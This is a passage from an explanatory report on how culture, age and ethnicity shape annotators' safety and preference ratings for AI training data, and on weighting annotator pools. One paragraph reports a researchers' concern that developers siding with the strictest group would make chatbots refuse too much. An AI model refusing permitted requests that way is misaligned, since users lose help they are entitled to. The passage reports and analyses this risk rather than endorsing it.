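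Hofstede (2002) replied that McSweeney concentrated on details of the IBM database and ignored the validation of the country differences on other data. He traced this validation back to a business school in Lausanne where he had taught while on leave from IBM. This is the right kind of reply, because a pattern that appears in unrelated samples can't be a quirk of IBM's hiring. But the quality of the validation has been questioned. McSweeney (2010), in *How Not to Do Cross Cultural Analysis*, examined a case study that Hofstede had used in several publications to show that his scores had predictive power, and found that it showed none. Minkov (2017), in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture*, wrote that the model "rests partly on faith" and that nobody had fully replicated it. Minkov had been Hofstede's co-author, which makes this criticism more damaging than the same criticism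 from an opponent.

The objection about sampling mostly doesn't apply to Inglehart and Welzel, because the World Values Survey aims for representative samples of whole populations. McSweeney's doubt about causes does apply. A country's average can be accurate and still only summarise many different groups, with no shared culture acting on them all. Inglehart and Welzel's best answer is that countries democratised the most after 1990 if their people's self-expression values that year were stronger than the existing level of democracy would predict. This relationship accounts for about half of the variation in how far countries changed. It suggests that average values matter for national politics, but it does not show that they shape an individual's choice between two chatbot replies.

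### Whether questions mean the same everywhere

Comparing averages also requires measurement equivalence, which means that people with the same attitude must give the same answer whichever country they live in. A question about trusting "most people" may bring neighbours to mind in a village and strangers in a large city. A question about God's importance fits a Catholic better than a Buddhist. If a question's meaning differs between two countries, their averages can differ even when their people have the same values.

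Survey respondents, like annotators, also differ in how generously they rate, and some tend to agree with any statement, a habit called acquiescence. Researchers who use Schwartz's questionnaires often correct for generous rating by subtracting each person's average rating from their answers, but this can't correct for differences in how people understand a question.

Schwartz and two colleagues found that his circle of values "fits somewhat less well in less developed societies", according to Strack and Dobewall. To see how much less, Strack and Dobewall took survey data from 33 countries and separated acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of content, from the values that the questions should measure. If the fit does weaken in poorer countries, comparisons will be least reliable for places that already have few annotators in alignment datasets.

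Inglehart and Welzel answer that the attitudes on their axes are easier to compare across cultures than most. They argue that specific religious beliefs vary enormously, but people for whom religion is important differ from people for whom it isn't in much the same ways everywhere. They also point out that different survey organisations get similar results. This shows that the results are repeatable, but respondents could misunderstand two surveys in the same way if the questions are nearly the same. The correlations with income and democracy are stronger evidence, since mistranslations would be unlikely to correlate with a country's wealth. These correlations support the broad ordering of countries more than they support small differences between countries that are close together on the cultural map.

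### How much country explains

Inglehart and Welzel claim that differences between countries "dwarf" the differences within them. The share of people who call God very important ranges from 3 per cent in the most secular countries to 98 per cent in the most traditional. On their cultural map, most nationalities are at least one or two standard deviations from the Italians, where the standard deviation measures how much individuals vary within a country.

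Even that leaves a good deal of overlap. If scores follow a bell curve and two countries' averages are one standard deviation apart, a random person from the lower-scoring country will outscore a random person from the higher-scoring one about 24 per cent of the time. At two standard deviations, the figure is 8 per cent.

By contrast, Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities*, found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter. They compared variation within countries to variation between countries in three datasets, covering about 169,000 people in all: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Values Survey samples from 62 countries. They argue that their findings refute strong claims that culture determines values. They also tested whether response style or the reference-group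 effect might have hidden real differences, and neither explained the result. The reference-group effect occurs when people judge themselves against those around them, so that a fairly obedient person in a very obedient country reports being average.

*An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports, from work in 82 countries, that individuals differ substantially in how they prioritize values, but the average rankings of most groups are similar.

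The two sides are partly measuring different things. Schwartz's values are abstract, and few people in any country oppose benevolence. Inglehart and Welzel selected questions on which countries differ sharply, such as religion and abortion, and then combined them. Combining questions raises the share of variance that country explains. Suppose country accounts for 10 per cent of the variance in each of five questions, or 1 unit between countries for every 9 within them. If the country differences all point the same way and individuals' departures from their country's average are unrelated across questions, averaging the five leaves the variance between countries at 1 and cuts the variance within them to 9/5, or 1.8. Country then accounts for 1/2.8 of the total, or about 36 per cent, but knowing someone's country still predicts their answer to any single question no better than before.

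An annotator comparing two replies makes one judgment at a time, which is more like answering one question than receiving a score on an axis. The values at stake also matter, because Fischer and Schwartz found that only conformity values, which concern obeying rules and not upsetting other people, looked like good candidates for measuring culture as shared meaning. A prompt about defying one's parents may therefore be better for finding national differences than one about helping a friend.

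## How much do preferences differ between populations, and how much within them?

Individuals' answers to a value survey can overlap a lot between countries even when the national averages differ. Annotators' ratings could overlap more or less than survey answers do, because annotators react to a particular comment or chatbot reply rather than a general question about religion or authority. Saakyan and colleagues tried to measure how much culture matters by reanalysing ratings from existing datasets. Those ratings concern harm, offence and stereotypes, not which of two replies someone prefers, so they are indirect evidence about preference data.

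The datasets are the eight that remained from their search of 1,062 records, in which they followed citations from well-known safety datasets and went through the papers of major conferences. The eight are DICES-990, PRISM, D3CODE, DIVE, CulturalFrames, CREHate, NLPositionality (judgments of hate speech) and Severity (ratings by people in eight countries of how upsetting they found 66 kinds of harmful content). No team balanced its annotators both by cultural background and by age, gender and ethnicity. Only the D3CODE team used a multilevel model, and it tested gender, age and social status one at a time.

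### Adding culture to the equation

Saakyan and colleagues assigned each annotator to a cultural zone on the Inglehart–Welzel map. They then asked whether the zone helps to predict ratings once the annotator's age, gender and ethnicity are known. Their model extends the equation for crossed designs by two terms:

y_ai = μ + D_a + C_a + u_a + v_i + w_ai

As before, y_ai is a score, μ is a baseline, v_i is the item's general harmfulness, and w_ai is the annotator's particular reaction to that item, mixed with error. D_a is the sum of the average effects of the annotator's age group, gender and, where the dataset records it, ethnicity. C_a is the average effect of the annotator's cultural zone. Everyone in a zone has the same C_a, so u_a now covers only how strict the annotator is compared with other people of the same zone and demographics. For yes-or-no ratings, the sum on the right is the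 log odds that the annotator answers "harmful".

This is a multilevel model because it separates variation due to individual annotators and items from variation due to groups. It treats u_a and v_i as draws from bell curves centred on zero and estimates each curve's width. Suppose one Peruvian annotator rates 40 comments and finds nearly all very offensive. A multilevel model attributes most of this pattern to that annotator's strictness, whereas an ordinary regression would count the ratings as 40 separate pieces of evidence that Latin Americans are strict.

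They fitted the model without the zone term, C_a, and then with it. In CREHate, adding the zone raised the log-likelihood, which measures how well a model fits the data, from −19,501.37 to −19,497.81. Twice that gain is 7.12. If zones made no difference, adding one coefficient would produce a value at least that large by chance about eight times in a thousand, so the improvement is statistically significant. Adding the zone also reduced the variance of u_a by 1.1 per cent.

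| Dataset | What annotators judged | Ethnicity in the model? | Does zone significantly improve the fit? | Fall in variance between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | stereotypes in images | no | yes | 18.5% |
| DICES-990 | safety of chatbot replies | yes | yes | 6.5% |
| D3CODE | offensiveness of comments | no | yes | 4.8% |
| Severity | severity of harmful content | yes | yes | 3.2% |
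| NLPositionality | hate speech | yes | no | 2.1% |
| CREHate | hate speech | yes | yes | 1.1% |
| PRISM | safety of chatbot replies | yes | yes | 1.1% |
| DIVE | harmfulness of images | yes | no | none |

Zone improves prediction in six of the eight datasets. The average fall in variance is 4.64 per cent across all eight, but 2.7 per cent without CulturalFrames. CulturalFrames also has a nested design, in which annotators from each country rated a separate set of images. If one country's images contained more stereotypes, the effect on ratings could appear in the model as a difference between annotators.

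The main result is that zone matters "beyond" age, gender and ethnicity. CulturalFrames and D3CODE didn't record ethnicity, so the full result holds for only four datasets. NLPositionality was unlikely to show an effect of zone because 97 per cent of its annotators belonged to a single one.

DIVE and CREHate show why the order of the terms matters. In DIVE, zone improves the model when it is the only group term, but not once the model includes demographics. All of DIVE's annotators lived in Britain or the United States, so ethnicity probably carries much the same information there as country of birth. In CREHate, zone made no clear difference by itself but did once the model included demographics. The dataset has two zones, one English-speaking and one called "West & South Asia", which here appears to mean Singaporeans and South Africans. Black annotators, many of them presumably South African,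 called posts hateful less often than White annotators did, which hid the difference between the zones. Among annotators of the same ethnicity, age and gender, those in the West & South Asia zone had about 28 per cent higher odds of calling a post hateful.

Saakyan and colleagues also tested which country to use when assigning raters to a zone. In PRISM, country of birth predicted ratings slightly better than country of residence. In DIVE, country of birth predicted ratings but nationality did not. The differences in fit are small, but they support using country of birth.

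### Clear but small

D3CODE has the strongest statistical evidence for an effect of culture. On its five-point scale, annotators in the African-Islamic zone rated comments 0.30 points more offensive than those in the English-speaking zone. The 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.24 to 0.36, is well above zero.

Within a zone, though, annotators' general strictness has a standard deviation of 0.64 points, more than twice the gap between the zones. If strictness follows a bell curve, a random annotator from the English-speaking zone is stricter than one from the African-Islamic zone about 37 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no gap. Even for the two zones furthest apart, African-Islamic and Confucian, the Confucian annotator is stricter 29 per cent of the time.

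A gap this small can be statistically clear because the uncertainty in an average shrinks as the number of annotators grows. With 1,000 annotators in each of two zones, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.03, and a gap of 0.30 would be ten standard errors from zero. With 20 in each zone, the standard error would be about 0.21, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

Differences in strictness between zones account for roughly 1 per cent of the total variance in D3CODE's ratings. In a model without group terms, about 22 per cent of the variance comes from differences in annotators' general strictness, another 22 per cent from differences between comments and topics, and the remaining 56 per cent from the residual, w_ai. Zone explains about 5 per cent of the variance in strictness.

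Culture could explain more than 1 per cent, because C_a has the same value for every comment and so captures only whether a zone is stricter *on average*. If annotators in one zone were stricter about insults to parents and more lenient about insults to politicians, the two differences could cancel out in C_a, and w_ai would include them along with the effects of careless clicks.

C_a also does not show that values are the cause. A zone could score higher because its members are more easily offended, or because they are more willing to use the top of a rating scale. One test is to replace the zone with the country's positions on the map's two value axes. In PRISM, zones predicted safety scores but the axes did not, separately or together. In D3CODE, the axes did predict ratings, but they reduced the variance between annotators by at most 3.2 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for zones.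 In DIVE, CREHate and Severity, the axes fitted the ratings somewhat better than zones did. So in PRISM and D3CODE, at least, zones seem to reflect something besides the two measured values, perhaps religion, language, or the kind of person who does online work in each place.

In D3CODE, the difference between women's and men's ratings also varied by zone. Women rated comments 0.26 points more offensive than men did in the English-speaking zone, but 0.28 points less offensive in the Confucian zone. These differences cancelled out across the whole dataset, where women and men gave almost the same ratings. The other seven datasets showed no clear evidence of such interactions between zone and demographic attributes. Saakyan and colleagues suggest that D3CODE may have been the only one able to detect them, because it is the largest and the only one that balanced gender and age within each zone.

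### Items that only one quadrant finds unsafe

Averages over thousands of items can hide sharp disagreement about a few. To look for such items, Saakyan and colleagues grouped countries into four quadrants by whether their values are traditional or secular and whether they lean towards survival or self-expression. They call an item "culturally sensitive" if annotators from exactly one quadrant would judge it unsafe. A developer who left out those annotators would treat the item as safe.

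In one comment from D3CODE, the commenter expresses disgust and asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need "to wise up". None of the eight annotators from the secular, self-expression quadrant found it offensive, but all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did.

With so few votes, raw percentages would overstate what anyone knows about the quadrants. The calculation therefore starts by treating every possible share of "unsafe" votes, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally likely, then updates on the votes. With five "unsafe" votes out of five, the probability that most people in the quadrant would call the comment unsafe is

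1 − 0.5⁶ = 0.984

With none out of eight, the probability is 0.5⁹, or 0.002. The score for the traditional, self-expression quadrant is the probability that it finds the comment unsafe and the other quadrant doesn't:

0.984 × (1 − 0.002) = 0.982

The score includes a similar factor for each further quadrant with enough votes. A quadrant needs at least three votes on an item, and where the data allow, those votes must not all come from one gender, age group or ethnicity. An item counts as culturally sensitive if exactly one quadrant scores above 0.5.

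By this standard, the rate was between 10.9 and 13.9 per cent in DIVE, DICES-990, D3CODE and CREHate, and 3 per cent in Severity. It was 11.1 per cent in NLPositionality, but that is one item out of nine. The average over the six datasets was 10.5 per cent. It fell to 3.4 per cent if the score had to exceed 0.7, and to 0.4 per cent if it had to exceed 0.9.

At the lower threshold, chance often makes an item "culturally sensitive" even when two quadrants have identical opinions. If half the people in each quadrant would call an item unsafe, and three votes are taken from each, the votes will differ enough to make the item "culturally sensitive" 22 per cent of the time at the 0.5 threshold and 3 per cent of the time at 0.7. These errors are most likely when opinion is evenly split, but the datasets contain many such items because their builders favoured divisive material.

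DICES-990 is more convincing because it has around 50 annotators per item. The share of its items that are sensitive falls only from 13.1 to 7.5 per cent at the stricter threshold. Annotators in India alone accounted for 107 of the 130 sensitive items, and annotators in the United States alone for the other 23. The Indian annotators were stricter in general. By the same probability estimate, a majority of them would call 223 of the 990 conversations unsafe, compared with 127 for the Americans. Some of the sensitive items may therefore reflect general strictness rather than disagreement about their particular content.

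The unsafe items a developer would miss by leaving out a group of raters make up about 10 per cent of all items with enough votes, although Saakyan and colleagues describe the figure as a share of unsafe items. The number missed depends on which group is absent. In D3CODE, a pool without the traditional, survival quadrant would miss 289 items, while one without the secular, survival quadrant would miss 12, partly because that quadrant had enough votes on fewer than a third of the items. The coding also sets a low bar for "unsafe" in D3CODE, counting any rating above the bottom of the scale.

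The paper describes its rates as a rough estimate. The true rates could be higher or lower because the available quadrants differ between datasets, and the demographic filter reduces confounding without eliminating it. A quadrant can also combine countries that have little in common, such as those of the Confucian and Orthodox zones. The paper acknowledges that dividing the world into zones is reductive, that the map may stigmatise developing countries, and that the World Values Survey omits some countries and has outdated figures for others. It also raises the concern that developers will always side with whichever group calls an item unsafe, which would make chatbots refuse too much and apply the strictest quadrant's rules to everyone.

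### From groups to persons

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographic attributes such as age and gender help predict how individual annotators judge toxic content. They started with a neural network that predicts each annotator's labels, whereas most classifiers predict only the majority label. They then added layers specific to demographic groups, so that the network could learn what annotators with the same attribute had in common. These layers didn't significantly improve its predictions, which suggests that a group's average rating may be a poor guide to its individual members' ratings.

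*Beyond Demographics* (2025), a later paper on which Orlikowski also worked, tested this again with large language models, which might make better use of demographic information than the earlier networks. It compared fine-tuning, or further training, on annotators' gender, age, race and education with fine-tuning on their own ratings. The demographic attributes again gave no significant improvement, while the annotators' own ratings improved predictions by a relatively large margin. The paper names its use of only four attributes as a major limitation. Others, such as religion or politics, might have been more useful.

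The variances from D3CODE show why past ratings are so much more useful. If the severity of each comment is known, a single rating from an annotator accounts for 28 per cent of the variance in general strictness. This is 0.43/(0.43 + 1.11), where 0.43 is the variance between annotators and 1.11 is the variance of w_ai. Five ratings account for 66 per cent. The annotator's cultural zone accounts for about 5 per cent, less than a fifth as much as a single rating.

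Demographics can predict ratings and still explain little of the difference between annotators. In the multilevel models, age, gender and ethnicity significantly improved the fit in six of the eight datasets, but reduced the variance between annotators by only about 5 per cent on average. An effect of that size can shift a population's average while barely helping to predict one person's answer.

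Past ratings can personalise a model for a user who has already rated many replies, but they provide no information about people who haven't rated any. For those people, a developer has only group averages, which describe the group rather than any individual in it.

### Which groups rank models differently?

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report on HUMAINE, a project that collected comparisons of 28 language models from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. Each participant chose a topic and chatted with two unnamed models side by side, sending every message to both. After at least three turns, the participant picked an overall winner or declared a tie, then did the same for qualities such as communication style and trustworthiness.

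HUMAINE's version of the Bradley–Terry formula adds the missing term for the annotator. For models X and Y it calculates an advantage,

η = (θ_X − θ_Y) + (g_X − g_Y)/√3

where θ_X is X's general score and g_X is the sum of three adjustments to it, for the annotator's age group, ethnicity and political affiliation. Dividing by √3 keeps the three combined on the scale of one. The probability that X wins is then

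e^η / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

where ν determines how common ties are. The adjustments simply add up, so the formula can't represent a preference peculiar to, say, young Hispanic Democrats.

Model rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it came second among the young and tenth among the old. Age therefore made more difference than country for this model. Petrova and colleagues chose it as an illustration, so it is probably an extreme case. Older people also declared slightly more ties, 12.5 per cent against 9.7 per cent for the youngest group.

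Ranks exaggerate some of these differences. Many of the lower-ranked models had scores too close to tell apart, so a tiny change in score could move one of them several places. An average shift of 1.3 places may therefore not mean much. Participants also picked their own topics, as in PRISM, so an age gap could arise because older and younger people ask about different things. The models date from 2025, so the ranking is already out of date.

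HUMAINE can't show how differences by ethnicity or age compare with cultural differences across the world, because it covers two countries that are both rich and English-speaking. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how widely their results apply. Within those two countries, however, preferences differed more by age than by ethnicity, so a developer who balanced annotators by ethnicity but not age would have missed the larger difference.

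Annotators called a tie in only 10 per cent of comparisons for overall winner, but in 65 per cent for trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been equally safe, or chats about football or recipes may have given annotators nothing to judge safety by. In the second case, the comparisons would also be unlikely to reveal group differences in safety preferences.

### Can a model stand in for missing annotators?

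Recruiting people from every quadrant is expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to answer as a member of a group. The usual method is demographic prompting, in which researchers describe a person in the prompt and ask the model for that person's rating. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) tested this method with GPT-4o and a Claude model on politeness and offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, a dataset with 1,484 annotators whose demographics were recorded.

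Any change to a prompt can change a model's answer. To test whether demographic details had an effect beyond this, Schäfer and colleagues compared demographic prompts with placebo prompts, which gave the imagined annotator a height, zodiac sign, house number and favourite colour. They report notable influences of gender, race and age, and observe that earlier studies found no such effects. One of those studies found that the wording of the prompt mattered more than the demographics in it.

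A model told to answer as an elderly woman may change its ratings without bringing them any closer to those of elderly women, particularly if it has learned a stereotype of them. *Beyond Demographics* gives reason to doubt that such prompts improve accuracy, because even models fine-tuned for the task weren't much better at predicting individuals' ratings when given demographic attributes.

Saakyan and colleagues tested whether models could predict the majority judgment in each quadrant, rather than one person's, on 7,119 items from DICES-990, CREHate and D3CODE. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, and prompted Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano with definitions of the value axes and a request to answer as an annotator from each quadrant. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of "unsafe" predictions that are correct with the share of unsafe items found, and compared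 them with a baseline that always predicts "unsafe".

The models beat the baseline on DICES-990 and CREHate but not consistently on D3CODE, the only one of the three with all four quadrants. There they did about as well as the baseline, or worse, for the secular, survival quadrant and the traditional, self-expression quadrant. These two quadrants have the fewest annotators in existing datasets, so they are where developers most need a substitute for human annotators. The success on DICES-990 is also modest, because American annotators judged only about 13 per cent of its conversations unsafe, and always predicting "unsafe" therefore gives an F1 of only 0.22 for them.

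These results may understate how well models can simulate annotators. All four models were small, and the two prompted ones ran with little reasoning effort, so larger models might do better. The answers they had to match were also uncertain, since a quadrant's majority sometimes rested on three votes. But a developer would still need to check a simulated annotator before using it, and that requires the human ratings the simulation was supposed to replace.

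In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) studied models in a related role, as judges of other models' behaviour. They recruited 60 annotators, five for each of 12 countries, and gave each 31 short scenarios. In a typical scenario, a chatbot helps someone with a practical task connected to a delusional or folk belief. The annotators judged whether the chatbot had endorsed the belief fully, partially or not at all. Four models then judged the same scenarios.

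Claude Opus 4.5 agreed most closely with the majority of each country's annotators, with a weighted kappa of 0.633, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 0.631. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Gemini 3 Flash chose the majority's answer 67.7 per cent of the time. Ayad and colleagues report that the AI judges tended to give one typical answer where the human majorities differed between countries. On scenarios about stereotyping, for instance, majorities in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter than majorities elsewhere.

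The differences between countries' annotators are less certain than that comparison implies. On the same measure, agreement among annotators from the same country averaged only 0.28, with 0.54 for Nigeria, 0.13 for India and 0.10 for France. When five people agree that little, replacing one of them could easily change the majority. Each country also had its own scenarios, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written to fit the local setting, so a country's annotators may look strict because their scenarios contained worse behaviour. Some annotators may have had only an ethnic connection to their country, since the recruiters accepted either a national or an ethnic affiliation.

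The judges agreed most with the human majority in countries where annotators agreed most with each other. Ayad and colleagues infer from this that some of the judges' apparent failure comes from disagreement within countries. A model can't reproduce a common French view of a scenario if French annotators don't have one.

Models did somewhat better at finding items that need human attention. Saakyan and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B to tell D3CODE's 485 culturally sensitive comments from 485 that all quadrants considered safe. Gemma-3-4B reached an F1 of 0.72, significantly above the baseline of 0.67. DeBERTa-Large reached 0.71, which fell just short of significance. Both models were better at recognising comments that every quadrant considered unsafe.

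Half the comments in that test were sensitive, compared with about 11 per cent in D3CODE as a whole. A classifier that found 72 per cent of the sensitive comments and wrongly flagged 28 per cent of the others would have an F1 of 0.72 in the balanced test. If only 11 per cent of comments were sensitive, about 24 per cent of those it flagged would be sensitive. A team looking for 100 sensitive comments would need annotators from all four quadrants to rate about 415 flagged comments, instead of about 910 chosen at random. The team would first need some culturally diverse ratings of similar material to train the classifier, because classifiers trained on D3CODE did not work on the sensitive items in CREHate or DICES-990.

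## Is it enough to balance or weight annotators by ethnicity or language?

A developer who has recruited annotators from several groups still has to decide how much each group's answers should count. The standard method comes from survey research. Every annotator in group g gets the weight

w_g = P_g / S_g

where P_g is the group's share of the target population and S_g is its share of the annotators.

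### Eight hundred from A, two hundred from B

A project has 800 annotators from group A and 200 from group B, and its organisers want the two groups to count equally. All the annotators compare the same two replies, and 70 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B prefer reply X. Without weighting, X gets 560 + 60 = 620 of the 1,000 choices, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a reward gap of 0.49 in X's favour.

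The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B. A's 560 choices for X now count as 350 and B's 60 count as 150, so X has 500 of the 1,000 weighted choices and the reward gap is zero.

The correction costs some precision, because 200 people now supply half the result. In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish proposed a measure of this cost, the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

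The blog Healthcare Economist explains effective sample size as the size of an equal-probability sample that would be about as precise as the weighted one. With 800 annotators weighted at 0.625 and 200 weighted at 2.5, the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, or 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640. If the project had recruited 500 people from each group, every weight would be 1 and the effective sample size would be the full 1,000.

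Kish's figure is an approximation. According to *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples*, he derived it for weights that vary for reasons other than statistical efficiency, as they do when a project corrects an unintended imbalance. The figure is slightly pessimistic here. An effective sample of 640 implies a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, but the standard error is 1.8 if the project fixed the size of each group in advance.

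A larger problem is that a gap of zero fits neither group. Fitted separately, A's choices give a gap of +0.85 and B's give −0.85. Weighting lowers the average loss per choice from 0.82 to 0.69 for B's annotators but raises it from 0.62 to 0.69 for A's. A separate reward for each group would lower it to 0.61 for both.

A gap of zero also leaves the odds of X against Y the same as in the starting model. If that model wrote X nine times for every Y, it will keep doing so for users from both A and B, unless developers choose a training method that doesn't rely on a single average.

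### From weights to a trained model

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested whether correcting the training data with weights improves a model. They used 3,000 English tweets, each with many labels for offensiveness and hate speech. They simulated two kinds of annotator by lowering the probability of applying those labels for one and raising it for the other, by between 5 and 30 percentage points.

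A representative pool had six lenient and six strict annotators per tweet, while a lopsided pool had six lenient and three strict. To correct the imbalance, the researchers duplicated each strict annotator's label, which is equivalent to doubling its weight. They trained a text classifier on each version and compared its predicted probabilities with the share of the original annotators who had applied the label.

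For offensiveness, the classifier trained on the corrected pool did about as well as the one trained on the representative pool, even when the two kinds of annotator differed greatly. Classifiers trained on the lopsided pools estimated probabilities less accurately, and the error grew with the difference between the annotators. F1 scores hardly changed, because they depend only on the yes-or-no verdict, which can stay the same when an estimate falls from 70 to 60 per cent. Reward models use the size of a preference as well as its direction, so errors in probability matter more for them.

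For hate speech, the correction brought no clear benefit across all tweets, but there were signs of improvement on those that divided the annotators most evenly. Eckman and colleagues suggest that positive labels, at 16.7 per cent of the total, were too few for the effect to show elsewhere.

The simulation's conditions were favourable to weighting because group membership was the only source of differences between annotators. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge this and add that weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics it uses are related to the annotators' answers.

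### The members of a group who sign up

In real projects, annotators from the same group may differ from the group's other members. Return to the worked case, and let B's 200 annotators resemble only a quarter of B, perhaps its urban graduates. Thirty per cent of that quarter prefer X, as the annotators did, but only 10 per cent of the rest do. B's true share for X is then

0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10% = 15%

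and the share in the whole population is

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 15% = 42.5%

So the population prefers Y by a reward gap of 0.30, but the weighted data show a tie. Weighting by group can't reveal the error, because B's annotators already have B's share of the total. Recruiting another thousand people in the same way would only make the false tie look more certain.

Weighting can leave most of the bias in a volunteer sample uncorrected. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) compared surveys of online volunteers with 24 benchmarks. Unweighted estimates were wrong by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The best weighting procedure reduced the average error to 6 points, removing only about 30 per cent of the bias.

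Pew Research Center reports that the choice of weighting variables mattered more than the statistical method. Weighting by demographics alone barely changed the surplus of Democrats in its samples. Adding political variables to basic demographics reduced the average error by a further 1.4 points. Increasing the sample size from 2,000 to 8,000 cut the margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5 points but left the bias at 6.3 points.

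Weighting can even make an estimate worse, as demographic weights sometimes did in two earlier studies that Pew Research Center cites. Suppose groups A and B are equal in size, and 70 per cent of A and 50 per cent of B prefer X, so the true share is 60 per cent. A's annotators match their group, but 90 per cent of B's annotators prefer X. A pool of 800 annotators from A and 200 from B gives an estimate of 74 per cent without weighting and 80 per cent with it, because weighting gives more influence to B's unrepresentative annotators.

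These surveys were American and asked about facts and opinions, so their error rates don't apply directly to preference data. But annotators also choose to take part. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on education and country. Indians who do this work may differ in many ways from Indians who have never heard of it.

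The amount of work each person does matters too. The median annotator in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations, and some completed many more. If developers gave every conversation the same weight, someone who completed 260 would count ten times as much as the median annotator. A group's data can then include thousands of choices that reflect only that person's opinions.

Screening annotators for agreement with the researchers, as the InstructGPT team did, can produce the same kind of bias. Members of B who share the researchers' tastes are more likely to pass, and a weight of 2.5 then amplifies their answers. Coyne calls it "self-defeat" when a pipeline asks annotators to reflect community standards but removes those who disagree with the designers.

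Developers can sometimes fix the problem by recording what distinguishes people who sign up from people who don't, such as education and urban residence in the worked case, and weighting by those traits too. But this works only if the pool includes some people from the underrepresented part of the group. If ten of B's 200 annotators came from the other three quarters of B, each would need a weight of 37.5. The effective sample size would fall to 69, and each of those ten people could move the overall result by 3.75 percentage points. If none came from there, the weight couldn't be calculated, because the formula would divide by zero.

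### Too many groups for the annotators

Weighting on more attributes is difficult because the number of combinations grows quickly. Adding six religions and four levels of education to DIVE's 30 groups would make 720, and a pool of 1,000 annotators would average 1.4 people in each. Many groups would have nobody, and others would have one person representing a large part of the population.

Survey researchers often use a method called raking, which adjusts the weights until each attribute separately matches the population. It needs far fewer people than weighting every combination, but it can leave the combinations wrong. Here is a case where raking would change nothing:

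| | Population | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Young, group A | 25% | 10% |
| Old, group A | 25% | 40% |
| Young, group B | 25% | 40% |
| Old, group B | 25% | 10% |

Half the annotators are young and half belong to group B, as in the population, so raking on age and group leaves every weight at 1. But old members of B make up only 10 per cent of the annotators, compared with 25 per cent of the population. If 10 per cent of them and 50 per cent of everyone else prefer X, the true share preferring X is 40 per cent, but the raked estimate is 46 per cent.

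This error arises only when a combination of attributes has an effect of its own. Matching age and group separately would be enough if their effects added up. The effects of different attributes don't always seem to add up, since women in D3CODE were stricter raters than men in one cultural zone and more lenient in another.

### Which population should the weights match?

Weighting annotators requires a target population, which developers have to choose. A model's users might come mainly from one group while it is used to make decisions about people in another. For example, a patient whose doctor consults a chatbot is affected by its answers without using it.

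With the original figures, where 70 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B prefer X, the choice of target can reverse the result:

| Target | Share of B in the target | Weighted share for X | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Users | 10% | 66% | +0.66 |
| People affected | 90% | 34% | −0.66 |

The shares of B are invented, but no statistical test could show which row is right. Coyne argues that the answer depends on why developers want annotators' judgments. If annotators merely extend the designers' judgment, there is little reason to weight by group. If they provide evidence of what a community thinks, the pool should match that community. If they provide evidence about harm, Coyne thinks diversity matters more than proportions, because people in a particular position may be the only ones who can foresee how a reply could hurt them.

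The requirements are stricter when annotators have authority to decide on the public's behalf. Coyne holds that this authority comes partly from their being a random or representative selection. Weights can make a pool of volunteers resemble the public on the recorded attributes, but they can't make it a random selection. Coyne also mentions the idea that minorities should have some influence even when they are too few to have it through numbers alone. That would justify giving B more than its population share, but as a political decision rather than a correction of the sample.

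Sometimes the choice of weights hardly matters because the groups agree. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten annotators picked the preferable action in each of a large set of scenarios. Their tendency to pick actions that expressed a given trait was consistent across the recorded nationality, age and gender groups, so reweighting those groups would barely change the average tendency. It might still change the results for individual scenarios, because group differences in opposite directions could cancel out when averaged across scenarios.

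### Ethnic categories outside their own country

Weighting by ethnicity can correct only for the categories on the form, and census offices design those categories around their own country's history. The 2020 US census classified people of Middle Eastern descent as White, whereas the DIVE dataset grouped them with East Asians. In Britain, "Asian" often suggests Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi descent, while in the United States it more often suggests Chinese, Korean or Filipino descent. A developer who combines the "Asian" columns from both countries may be averaging the preferences of quite different groups.

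Some governments don't collect these figures. France's census, for example, doesn't ask about ethnicity, so a project with French annotators has no official value of P_g to use in the formula. Eckman and colleagues stress that weighting requires good population benchmarks and annotators who answer the same questions accurately, but annotators sometimes give false answers.

An ethnic category designed for one country may include nearly everybody in another. Suppose a project recruits 1,000 people in India and asks for their ethnicity on an American form. If almost all of them tick "Asian", that group makes up almost all of both the population and the pool, so its weight is close to 1. Weighting would not correct a pool made up mainly of upper-caste Hindus from large cities. The form doesn't record religion, caste, region or mother tongue, all of which divide Indian society.

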